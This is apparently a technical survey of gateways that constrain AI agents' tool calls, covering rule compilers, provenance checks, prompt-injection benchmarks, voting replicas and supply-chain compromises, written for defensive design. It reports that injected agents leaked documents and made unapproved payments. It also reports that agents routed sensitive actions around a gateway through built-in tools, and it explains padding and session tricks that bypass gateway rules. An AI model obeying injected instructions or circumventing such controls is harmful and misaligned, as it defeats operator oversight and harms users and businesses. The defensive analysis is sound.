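In a smaller test, a planted instruction told an agent to email a top-secret document to an outsider. An agent whose prompt forbade such leaks sent the document in all five trials, but agents behind FORGE never sent it. The researchers also tried FORGE on a drug-safety system that several of them had helped build. Without FORGE, its agents queried a government database without approval 40 times in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made no unapproved queries, and all 15 answers were still correct. The agents responded to each block by requesting approval and trying again, which lengthened the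 average run from 59 to 67 seconds.

### NOMOS and the translation of written rules

FORGE's guarantee applies only after someone has written the policy in Datalog. Companies write their rules in ordinary language. A language model can translate them, but Palumbo and colleagues offer no guarantee for the translation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied how such translations go wrong and built a compiler that catches some of the errors. All three work at Corners, the company that developed the system, and they tested it themselves.

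For each kind of business, a person first prepares a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and records which arguments each condition reads and which tools can change it. The compiler then splits the written policy into clauses, and a model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools the clause should restrict. The model does this five times. An ordinary program checks every candidate rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects any rule that could not work. The compiler then keeps the matches that appear in a majority of the attempts.

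One clause in the retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. The checking program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. In the airline policy, the model required customer confirmation for eight tools that only read information, so the agent would have needed the customer's permission to check a flight's status.

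Defects of this kind affected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer. When Yu and colleagues compiled a separately generated set of candidates with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting rules for the airline and 3 of the 5 for the retailer could not function.

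A rule can also run without error and still misstate the policy. One clause told staff to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and the compiler once turned it into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. To find such errors, NOMOS replays its rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. It flags any rule that would have refused nearly every use of a tool in the successful conversations. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 uses. The test misses smaller errors. The airline rules block some cabin upgrades that the written policy allows, and no check flagged them. Two rules that each pass the checks alone can also block each other.

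The finished gate decides using tool results and what the user has written, and it ignores the agent's own claims. An agent that has read a false approval in a delivery note therefore can't get a call through by repeating it. Each user confirmation covers only one change. If a fact is missing, a rule that requires it blocks the call, while a rule that forbids something lets the call pass. The compiler therefore writes approvals as requirements, so that a missing approval blocks the call.

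In NOMOS, the user's word can authorize a change, which suits an airline passenger changing their own booking. The shop would need to be more careful about trusting its user, because that user is the customer who wants the refund and may be the attacker. A customer's "yes, go ahead" shows that they want the money, but the shop has to confirm from its own records that it owes it.

#### The same rules with two different models

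Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS on τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. They then gave the same ten airline rules to an agent running the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The violation rates below are fractions of the calls that changed something, such as a booking.

| Tasks and model | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with the gate |
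|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline, Llama | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Retail, Gemma | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The gate greatly reduced violations with both models, as it should if its decisions don't depend on the model. Llama's remaining violation rate is very uncertain, however, because it is based on only 28 calls (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 22.6%).

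Llama's higher completion rate includes many conversations in which it changed nothing. It completed 117 of its 250 airline conversations with the gate, and even if each of those 28 calls came from a different successful conversation, the other 89 successes ended without a change. Many of the airline tasks evidently require the agent to refuse the customer's request, and the benchmark gives full credit for that. The test shows that the gate prevents harmful changes, but it gives little evidence that Llama can still do much useful work behind it.

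The retail result is better evidence that the gate makes an active agent more compliant, because the number of changes barely fell. Just over half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules.

The researchers measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, not with the gate's own judgments. The rates still depend on how one interprets the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the airline violation rate for Gemma without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with the gate stays at 2.6%. When the researchers asked another model to judge a sample of 160 calls, it agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time. More than half of the disagreements concerned how the agent had to obtain confirmation.

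### Deriving the rules from the request

A fixed set of rules has to suit every task, so several designs instead work out the agent's permissions from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model plans the task from the request alone and a second, isolated model handles the untrusted text. An interpreter carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. In Progent (2025), a model writes rules about tools and arguments for each task, and ordinary code enforces them.

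User requests often omit details that matter for security. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on a set of simulated banking tasks, 16 attacks got through. Twelve of them occurred in two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. The rules Progent derived from those requests could not specify the right account, so they also accepted the attacker's.

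*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks where the values in a tool call came from. If a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, ToolFence permits a payment only when the account number comes from that bill. It blocks an otherwise identical payment if the account number comes from some other message. It also tracks how far the task has progressed and how much of each permission the agent has used, so the agent cannot make the approved payment twice.

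When the agent needs a tool that nobody foresaw at the start, an isolated model reviews the proposed call and can grant a new permission, which fixed code then enforces. This lets the agent finish more tasks, but the limits now depend partly on a model's judgment. In the researchers' own tests, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

These designs fit an assistant that works for the person making the request, but the shop's agent works for the shop and takes requests from customers. If its permissions were derived from a customer's email asking for a $5,000 refund, they would allow that refund. The shop's own rules therefore have to set the limits, though the request can narrow them further, for example to the one order the customer mentions.

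### Rules or a model as the judge

Some rules, such as "refund only reasonable complaints," need interpretation and can't be reduced to conditions on a call. A gateway could leave these to a model judge. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with a judge modeled on PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change something. The agent completed about as many airline tasks either way, but conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with the judge and 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. The quality of the judge also mattered. When the researchers used a model on their own machines as the judge, the agent completed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with NOMOS.

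Checking fixed rules takes very little time. NOMOS needs about 0.003 milliseconds per decision, and FORGE's monitor had a median of 0.19 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once. Open Agent Passport's median is 53 milliseconds, which includes looking up the passport and signing the decision but not the network trip to the server. Even that is short compared with the seconds a model can take to produce its next step.

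*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the approaches. It applies explicit rules first, then checks where data came from, and then assesses the meaning of whatever remains unresolved. On 1,220 benchmark cases, the system caught 96.59% of unsafe actions, missing about one in thirty, and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. A limit such as the shop's $500 belongs in the first stage, because explicit rules always give the same verdict for the same amounts.

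### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, shows most clearly how much protection hinders an agent's legitimate work. It gives an agent ordinary banking, travel, office and Slack messaging tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the tool results. It measures how often the attacker succeeds and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the system and then with it.

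| System | Tested by | Tasks | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, rules on where arguments come from | Palumbo and colleagues | All four kinds | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, no important calls after untrusted text | Palumbo and colleagues | All four kinds | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
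| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Progent, rules written by a model | Yu and colleagues | Banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 2.0 points fewer |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the teams used different models. Both the "before" and "after" figures for FORGE were measured with a simple defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The Progent figures come from a competitor that used a fairly small model to write Progent's rules. Progent's own developers report that 1.0% of attacks succeed and that task completion falls by about three points. For CaMeL's main configuration, Yu and colleagues cite a drop in task completion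 from 84% to 77%.

The two FORGE rows show results for different rules on the same system. The stricter policy comes from an earlier system, FIDES, and forbids any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted text. It stopped hardly any more attacks than the argument rules did, and the agent completed about half as many tasks under it. The shop could not use it because every case begins with a customer's email, which counts as untrusted text. Even under the argument rules, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without them.

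NOMOS reduced task completion most where legitimate work looked most like an attack. Its main rule allows the agent to send or write only to targets that the user has named. In many of the Slack tasks, the agent has to read a message to find out whom to contact or which page to open, and the rule treats those targets the same as an attacker's. In banking, users more often name the recipient or pay someone they have paid before, so the rule interferes with fewer tasks. How much legitimate work a provenance rule blocks therefore depends heavily on the job, and the shop would have to measure it on its own cases.

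AgentDojo has no written company policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. They already knew the attacks, and they revised the banking policy once after seeing it obstruct legitimate tasks. Both probably made the results look better than they otherwise would. The banking rules still worked with the second model, Llama. The success rate of attacks fell from 44.1% to zero, and the share of tasks it completed fell only from 37.5% to 35.4%.

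Attacks can cause damage even when their measured success rate is zero, because the benchmark counts only those that reach the attacker's exact goal. In 11 of 140 attack runs behind the NOMOS gate, the Llama agent obeyed an injected request for a payment but sent the money to someone the account holder had paid before. The rules allowed this because they accepted any known recipient. The payments totaled $41,250, including four transfers of $10,000 each during a task in which the user had only asked a question. A per-transfer limit would have stopped those four only if it had been below $10,000. A daily limit, like the shop's, would have capped the loss regardless of payment size, but only if the gateway had correctly tracked how much the agent had already sent.

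## What would it take to stop any single machine from approving an agent's call?

FORGE, NOMOS and the other systems above all depend on the machine that checks the calls working properly. An attacker who takes over that machine can approve any refund, even one the rules forbid. The CRUTIAL gateway removed this weakness for power-grid commands by having several machines vote. To do the same for tool calls, the shop's payment tool would have to refuse any refund approved by fewer than f+1 replicas. To enforce the daily limit, the replicas would also have to agree on the order of refunds.

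### Copies that share the work

Load-balanced copies of a gateway still let a single machine approve a call, because each copy decides alone. An attacker who controls one copy and has also hijacked the agent can repeat a forbidden call until it reaches that copy. If the load balancer picks among three copies at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten attempts will reach it.

Load balancing can break the shop's limit even without an attacker. If each of three copies kept its own running total, each would allow $500 a day and the shop could pay out $1,500. The copies therefore need a shared record.

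*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that can run as several processes at once, all sharing one store for rate-limit counts and for the single-use numbers that prevent anyone from replaying an old message. The gateway uses off-host authorization, meaning that it runs on a machine for which the agent holds no credentials, so a hijacked agent cannot rewrite its own rules. It also ties every tool call to the latest message signed by a user, so text that merely claims to come from the owner carries no authority.

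Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 language models. The models that faced all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model reached a tool, which follows almost directly from the rules, since they denied the caller those tools. More surprisingly, in two agent programs that kept their own built-in tools for running commands and opening files, the model used those tools for the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Kodathala therefore recommends disabling such tools, as well as closing the agent's other network routes and keeping passwords on the gateway.

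These measures protect the gateway from the agent, but not from an attacker who breaks into the gateway's own machine. Kodathala says that a fully compromised host defeats the design. The attacker would also find the passwords there.

#### Sessions

Sessions used to make it harder to spread calls over several copies of a gateway. Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a client could open a session and send its identifier with every later request, so the copies needed either a shared session store or a load balancer that always sent a client to the same copy. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes a flaw in how agentgateway, an open-source project hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, handled sessions. Guan opened a session on a route to a sensitive server, where the rules denied all traffic, and then reused it on a route where the rules allowed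 everything. The gateway applied the permissive rules but sent the call over the existing connection to the sensitive server. The project rated the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10. Since version 1.4.0, the gateway records which server each session belongs to and rejects a mismatch.

The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so a gateway cannot mix them up. This also suits a voting gateway, because a replica can judge a request without having seen an opening exchange. A replica that has just restarted has no sessions to restore, but it still needs the day's refund total.

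### When a check cannot finish

Whether agentgateway fails open or closed can depend on how someone words a rule. To save memory, it inspects only a limited amount of each message. Before version 1.4.0, a rule checked only the first part of an oversized message, but the tool received all of it. Guan got a forbidden phrase past a rule by putting a lot of padding before the phrase. In newer versions, a rule that needs the whole message fails to evaluate if the message is too large. However, a "deny" rule that fails to evaluate still doesn't block anything.

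If the shop's rule reads the amount from the message body, "deny refunds above $500" would let through a $5,000 refund with enough padding, while "require the amount to be at most $500" would block it. The project's documentation recommends the second form wherever a failed check must stop the request.

Other designs refuse by default. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents' actions, treats an action as denied if a failure prevents the system from producing a valid record of its decision. aiAuthZ denies any tool that its policy does not mention and reports the denial as an error so that the agent's software cannot treat it as a result. Microsoft's toolkit adopted a fail-closed procedure for approvals in September 2026, according to a design record cited in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026).

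### The nearest thing to a voting gateway for agents

As of October 2026, no well-documented gateway for agents appears to combine voting replicas with a tool that refuses any call with fewer than f+1 approvals, though several come close. New designs appear so often that such a gateway may well exist.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) proposes a Byzantine fault-tolerant version of SAGA, a system that controls which agents may contact one another. The database would run on 3f+1 machines and the controller, which applies the access rules, on 3g+1, where f and g are the numbers of faulty database machines and controllers to tolerate. According to the paper, general-purpose replication would slow the controller considerably. Because SAGA governs contact between agents, the design would need more work before it could serve as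 a gateway that checks refunds.

*BATS*, a self-published white paper, goes further and claims that its system requires a Byzantine quorum for every operation an agent initiates. A quorum is the number of replicas that must agree before the operation can proceed. Its goal is the closest match, but a project's description of itself is weak evidence that the system works.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) has several language models examine a proposed change to a cloud system and sign their votes. A single gate then verifies the signatures and carries out the change. The design protects against a mistaken voter but assumes that the gate runs on a trusted machine. An attacker who controlled the gate could make changes without any votes.

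### Making the votes count

The tool has to check the approvals. As with CRUTIAL's signing key, no replica may hold anything that would let it get a refund accepted by itself, such as the payment service's password.

Current gateways often hold the credentials needed to make a call. Red Hat (2025) describes an MCP gateway that exchanges a user's broad access token for a narrow one for each tool server. If a server does not support such tokens, the gateway fetches a key from a password vault. This keeps broad credentials away from the tool servers, but any gateway copy that can fetch a key can also use it. Podala Narasimha's design is a better starting point because it gives the credentials to the tool servers, which can check votes before using those credentials.

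One way to check votes is to give every replica its own signing key and have the tool server require signatures from f+1 different replicas, counting each replica only once. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar scheme with approvals from three named parties. All 1,000 attempts to get approval with one genuine signature and one forgery failed, and a check for duplicates caught an attempt to count the same key twice.

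The tool server could instead require a threshold signature, for which each replica holds only a share of the signing key. At least f+1 replicas must work together to produce one, and the tool server then verifies it against a single public key. According to *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which studies approvals for robots controlled by language models, this avoids verifying each approval separately but requires a distributed signing procedure and more assumptions about setup. With only two or three approvals, separate signatures are probably simpler.

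The third possibility is to put the key in a trusted component inside each replica, as CRUTIAL did. *Troxy* (Li, Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2018) is a more recent version built with Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates a small program from the rest of the machine. The client opens an ordinary encrypted connection to one replica, where only the isolated program holds the connection's key. That program passes the request to all the replicas, waits for f+1 matching replies and encrypts the result. The rest of the replica can delay messages but cannot change them without being detected.

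Troxy's protection of replies matters for agents because tool results go into the model's context. Without that protection, a compromised replica that could not approve a refund alone could still add a prompt injection to the result of an order lookup. Since Troxy works with unmodified clients, the same approach should let existing MCP clients use a voting gateway.

#### A payment service that cannot count

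Many payment services accept requests that carry a secret key and cannot check the replicas' votes. The shop would have to put its own tool server in front of such a service to verify the votes and hold the key. That server could pay any refund by itself, so the shop would still depend on one machine, but a safer one, because a program that verifies signatures and forwards refunds can be small enough to test thoroughly. If the payment service instead accepts public-key signatures from a scheme that lets the replicas split the signing key, they can sign each refund jointly, and none of the shop's machines can pay one alone.

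The signatures must also cover the exact call. If they covered only the name of the refund tool, an attacker could reuse the signatures for a $50 refund on a $5,000 one. *SecureClaw* (2026) therefore ties its final check to the specific request and makes that check at the component that carries out the action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested several signing rules, including two out of three, in an experiment. As expected, attackers always got a false claim acted on when they had enough signers and never did otherwise.

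### Two refunds at once

Counting votes is not enough to enforce the shop's daily limit. Suppose the shop has paid $300 today and refunds A and B, each for $150, arrive together. The gateway has three replicas and needs two approvals.

| Replica | Refund A | Refund B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, receives A first | Approves | Refuses |
| Correct, receives B first | Refuses | Approves |
| Compromised | Approves | Approves |
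| Total approvals | 2 | 2 |

Both refunds go through, and the shop has paid $600. Each correct replica applied the rule properly to the calls in the order it received them. If the third replica had crashed instead, each refund would have had one approval and neither would have gone through, although the shop could have afforded one.

The standard remedy is state machine replication. As *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) explains, every replica starts from the same state and processes the same commands, and the current state and the command determine the result. The replicas may process two commands in different orders only if the commands commute, meaning that swapping them never changes the final state or either response. Two order lookups commute, but two refunds do not, because near the limit, approving the first can block the second. The shop can therefore limit agreement on order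 to the calls that affect its total.

A single gateway orders calls by handling them one at a time. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that updates an agent's budget in one indivisible step before each action. The gateway's guarantee against forbidden combinations of actions holds only if it admits calls one after another. Several replicas, however, have to agree on which call comes first.

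#### Why a larger majority is not enough

Adding a fourth replica and requiring three approvals would stop refunds A and B from both passing. Even if the compromised replica approved both, each refund would still need approval from two correct replicas. That makes four approvals, but the three correct replicas can give only three because each approves only one refund.

The limit also fails with smaller refunds. Suppose refunds A, B and C of $100 each arrive together when the total is already $300. Each correct replica can approve two of them before reaching the $500 limit. One approves A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. Each refund then has approvals from two correct replicas, the compromised replica supplies the third, and the shop again pays $600 in total. The replicas have to agree on the order of the refunds before applying the limit.

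#### Agreeing on the order

Bessani, Sousa and Alchieri (2013), in *State Machine Replication for the Masses with BFT-SMaRt*, describe an open-source library that does this. When nothing goes wrong, it works as follows:

1. The client sends its request to every replica.
2. One replica, the leader, proposes which request or batch of requests comes next.
3. Each replica that finds the proposal valid tells the others so.
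4. A replica that has heard this from a quorum announces that it accepts the proposal. Once a quorum has accepted, the position is final.
5. Every replica processes the requests in the agreed order.

The library needs n replicas, with n greater than 3f, and a quorum of more than (n+f)/2. With the minimum of 3f+1 replicas, the quorum is 2f+1, or three out of four when f = 1. Two such quorums share at least

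2(2f+1) − (3f+1) = f+1

replicas. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is correct, and a correct replica will not accept two different requests for the same position. If refund A comes first, every correct replica approves A and refuses B. The payment tool then needs only f+1 approvals, because one of them must come from a correct replica and all the correct replicas have the same total.

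Veronese and colleagues reduced the number of machines to 2f+1 by using a trusted counter that stamps each message with the next number and never uses a number twice. A compromised leader therefore cannot tell one replica that refund A is number 8 and another that refund B is number 8. This guarantee holds only if nobody can tamper with the counter.

A restarted replica also has to catch up on the total. In BFT-SMaRt, one of the other replicas sends it a saved copy of the state, and the rest send logs of later requests. The library's default settings cover machines that malfunction in arbitrary ways. An operator worried about attackers must change those settings to use digital signatures, which protect better against malicious machines.

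### KedgeFlow and permissions that work once

A daily limit applies to different refunds that share a budget. An agent can also try to use the same approval twice, which is the main problem *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses. The paper considers three failures: an agent changes an action after someone has approved it, two tasks use one permission at the same time, or an agent repeats an operation because the response was lost.

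In the shop, the process would run like this:

1. The agent proposes a refund of $150 on a particular order. A controller outside the agent checks the proposal against the policy and any evidence that the policy requires.
2. The controller signs a grant for exactly that refund. The grant refers to an allowance that works once. If the controller later replaces the grant, the new one refers to the same allowance.
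3. The agent sends the grant with its tool call. The gateway verifies who is calling and compares the call with the grant.
4. The gateway claims the allowance in etcd, a database that all the gateways share. The database checks that the allowance is unused and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two gateways cannot both claim it.
5. The gateway obtains a credential for the payment tool, checks that the policy has not changed in the meantime, and sends the refund.
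6. It records the result. If it cannot tell whether the refund went through, it records the outcome as unknown.

He and Yu tested the claiming step by having 32 or 128 clients compete for each of up to 32 allowances at once. The clients' 6,560 attempts produced 82 successes, exactly one for each allowance. When He and Yu sent 32 identical calls to the gateway simultaneously, one took effect and the gateway refused the other 31. The gateway also refused calls in which the agent had altered the target or the arguments, and these refusals did not use up the allowance.

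These are good tests of the mechanism under favorable conditions. All three members of the database ran on one computer, the target was a mock-up, and scripts stood in for the controller's decision and the hijacked agent. When He and Yu deliberately gave the system a permissive policy, it carried out a harmful action with a valid grant.

KedgeFlow's gateways are still load-balanced copies. Each can obtain the target's credentials, and He and Yu assume that no attacker can modify the gateway, the controller or the shared database. The database can keep working if one of its three members crashes, but its protocol does not tolerate a member that misreports what it has stored. To stop any single machine from approving a call, the shop would have to replicate the controller and the database with a Byzantine protocol and have the payment tool check the votes.

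KedgeFlow also would not have stopped refunds A and B from exceeding the limit together, since each has its own allowance. He and Yu give a similar example, in which a service needs two of its three machines to stay up and two agents each have permission to take a different machine out of service. Either action is safe alone, but together they would leave only one machine running. Preventing this would require shared reservations, which He and Yu leave to future work.

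One part of the design suggests a less demanding remedy for the shop. A grant can name a condition that the target must check in the same step as the action. The shop could make each approval valid only while the day's total is still $300. The payment tool would pay whichever refund arrived first, raise the total to $450 and reject the other. The replicas would only have to check that the stated total plus the new refund is at most $500. Since that verdict depends only on the call, 2f+1 replicas would be enough, and they would not have to agree on the order of the calls. This works only if the payment tool keeps the total itself and can check it and pay in one step.

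#### When the answer gets lost

Suppose the payment goes through but the reply never reaches the agent. A person might call the payment company, but an agent is likely to try again, and the customer may be paid twice for a $450 coffee machine, receiving $900.

In He and Yu's test of this case, the mock target made the change and then returned an error, so the gateway recorded the outcome as unknown. When the agent called again with a new request number, the gateway refused because the first call had used the allowance. A later query to the target can confirm that the change took place, but it can't repeat the change or restore the allowance. If the refund had failed, the customer would have to wait until someone verified the failure and the controller issued a new permission.

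The record that an approval has been used must also survive failures. In the system described in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the program that carries out an action also records that the approval has been used, so a later bookkeeping failure cannot make the approval usable again. The paper adds that measurements had shown the need for single-use approvals. A gateway can also crash between claiming an allowance and sending the call, which uses up the permission without restoring it. He and Yu identify five such intervals in their own system but did not test crashes in any of them.

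The difficult part is recognizing when two calls request the same refund. BFT-SMaRt stores the number of each client's latest request and the reply it sent, so it can answer a repeated request without processing it again, but a hijacked agent can make a repeat look new by changing the number. KedgeFlow has a related gap because it cannot detect when two separately issued allowances are for the same refund. The shop would do better to identify refunds by something the agent cannot invent, such as the order and the item. If the payment service accepts that identifier and ignores duplicates, it provides a second safeguard.

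### What voting costs

Voting on fixed rules would add little to an agent's waiting time, because agents are already slow. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The rule check itself takes negligible time, but voting adds messages between replicas. BFT-SMaRt's normal procedure takes five messages in sequence, from the client's request to the replies. If the replicas were in different cities and each message took 20 milliseconds, the sequence would take 100 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time of the fastest model call. It would take much less inside one data center.

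The number of calls the gateway can handle falls more noticeably. Troxy's isolated component alone reduced performance by up to 43% in tests with small messages on a local network. A shop that issues a few refunds a minute would not notice the loss, but agents that trade securities might. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that handle money, warns that multiple signatures and special key-holding hardware may be too slow for high-frequency financial operations.

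Votes from models or people take far longer. The panel of models in Semantic Quorum Assurance added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk, about as long as another agent step. *AuthGuard-R* notes that waiting for supervisors to approve an action may take longer than all the cryptography.

#### Stopping in the middle of a task

When a voting gateway on a control network fails closed, a command does not arrive, but an AI agent may already be halfway through a task when its gateway does the same. The agent might have emailed a customer that a $450 refund is on its way before the gateway stops approving refunds. Or it might have paid the refund but be unable to tell the customer, who then asks for it again.

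The shop can limit the damage with a rule that allows the confirmation email only after the payment tool has reported success. The gateway should also return different errors for a refund that breaks the rules and one it cannot check. If the refund breaks the rules, the model can reasonably look for another solution. If the gateway cannot check it, the agent's software should save the task and wait, since a model that treats an outage as a refusal may try smaller amounts or other tools.

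*Faramesh* can suspend a call until it receives an outside signal, such as a person's approval, and then evaluate the call again under the current rules and records. An operator could handle outages the same way. The second evaluation is necessary because other refunds may have used up the day's limit while the call was waiting.

The shop could also let order lookups continue during an outage and stop only the refunds. This would keep the agent partly useful, but lookups reveal customers' names and addresses, so an attacker who wanted those would have a reason to cause the outage. The agent also couldn't reverse the completed half of a task during the outage, because canceling a refund is another call that changes something and has to wait for the same votes.

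## Which failures does replication leave untouched?

Voting protects against an attacker who takes over machines one at a time, but not against a common-mode fault, a single flaw that makes several replicas fail in the same way.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of taking over each of three gateway machines. If the machines are load-balanced copies, the attacker needs only one, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If the machines vote, the attacker needs two, and the chance falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. If there is also a 2% chance that all three share a flaw the attacker can use, the risk for the voting gateway rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or 2.7%, and about three-quarters of that comes from the shared flaw.

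| Gateway | Risk with no shared flaw | Risk with a 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Three load-balanced copies | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Three voters, two approvals needed | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Five voters, three approvals needed | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Going from three voters to five lowers the risk from 2.7% to 2.1%, and adding more voters never brings it below 2%. Halving the chance of a shared flaw lowers the risk to 1.7% with only three voters.

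### Rules that nobody wrote

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for agents, with checking code backed by mathematical proofs. One of the paper's own policies initially had a gap. It governed an example agent that has to email the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The first version required the email's text to carry a "Public" label, so any public text would pass, even if it had nothing to do with the report.

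When the researchers replayed calls captured from live agents, this policy admitted five that a simpler, hand-written check rejected. Voting replicas would have approved all five, since each call satisfied the policy as written. The researchers then added a rule that the text must come from the step that removes the report's private fields. As the researchers point out, an agent could still put an attacker's text through that step, so another rule is needed to prevent it.

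### One message, two readings

A gateway and a tool may interpret the same call differently, so the gateway can check one meaning while the tool acts on another. The padding flaw in agentgateway, where a rule checked only the start of a long message, was one such mismatch. Guan describes another in gateways that translate tool calls for older web services. These gateways insert a call's arguments into the address or headers of a web request. In the shop, order number 12345 might become the last part of an address. If the gateway copies the argument unchanged, an order "number" containing web-address punctuation can redirect the request to a different operation.

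Agentgateway now encodes these characters so the web service treats them as plain text. It also accepts only the headers listed in the service's description, and an argument can no longer replace a protected header.

JSON, the format of MCP messages, can cause a similar problem. A message might contain the refund amount twice, first as 50 and then as 5,000. Some programs use the first value and others the last. Signing the exact message doesn't help, because the signature is valid under both readings. It is safer for the replicas to write a new message from the values they checked, sign it and discard the original.

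### False information that every replica trusts

Many rules depend on facts from outside the gateway, such as a customer's email address. If an attacker has altered a directory, three replicas that consult it all get the same wrong answer. Agenra lets an application name in advance the one lookup that may supply an address. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra rejects both addresses for the rest of the task. This can catch a change made during the task, but Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that its monitor will use an address that was wrong from the start.

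Rules also rely on tools doing what their descriptions claim. The closest documented case of this failing is postmark-mcp, an MCP server that sends email for agents. According to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*, its developer published fifteen working versions, then added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The article estimates that this affected about 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

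The shop's gateway would have received a permitted call to email the right customer, and every replica would have approved it. The tool server added the extra recipient after the vote. Restricting which computers the tool server could contact might not have helped, because the copy left as part of an ordinary email. A second check between the tool server and the mail service could have caught the extra recipient by comparing the actual recipients with the approved ones.

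One weak point can affect many tools at once. SC Media's *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (2025) describes a flaw at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers. It let researchers at the security company GitGuardian obtain a single token that gave them control of more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. Smithery fixed the flaw within two days of their report, and there is no sign that anyone exploited it.

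### The same software on every machine

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies put between their applications and AI models. Because it holds the companies' keys to those models, it attracts attackers, who got malicious code into its official releases twice in 2026. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company behind LiteLLM traces the first case, in March, to a compromised security scanner in the system that builds its software.

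LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company began signing its container images and let only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish a release. That did not prevent the second attack. *What we are changing after October 21* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that the company's own system built, signed and published a malicious version on that date.

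The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes the company's analysis of the attack. In May, someone put a master key into a public code repository. The team noticed and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October, the attacker used it to obtain a token with the owner's rights over all of LiteLLM's code, and then the tokens of two engineers. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one token and approved it with another.

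The release process was in effect a small voting system with f = 1. It required two approvals, but a single leaked key made it possible to get both. A voting gateway could fail the same way if one administrator's password gave access to all its replicas.

The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the bad container images were available for about two and a half hours, including under the tag that marks the latest version. If a voting gateway's replicas had installed the latest version at every restart, they would all have installed the malware. On CRUTIAL's 20-minute recovery cycle, each replica would have restarted at least seven times in that window, and these restarts, which are meant to remove attackers, would have installed the malware.

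A simple precaution is to install new versions on each replica on a different day. LiteLLM withdrew the bad release in under three hours, so at most one replica would have received it. This helps only if someone discovers the malware quickly.

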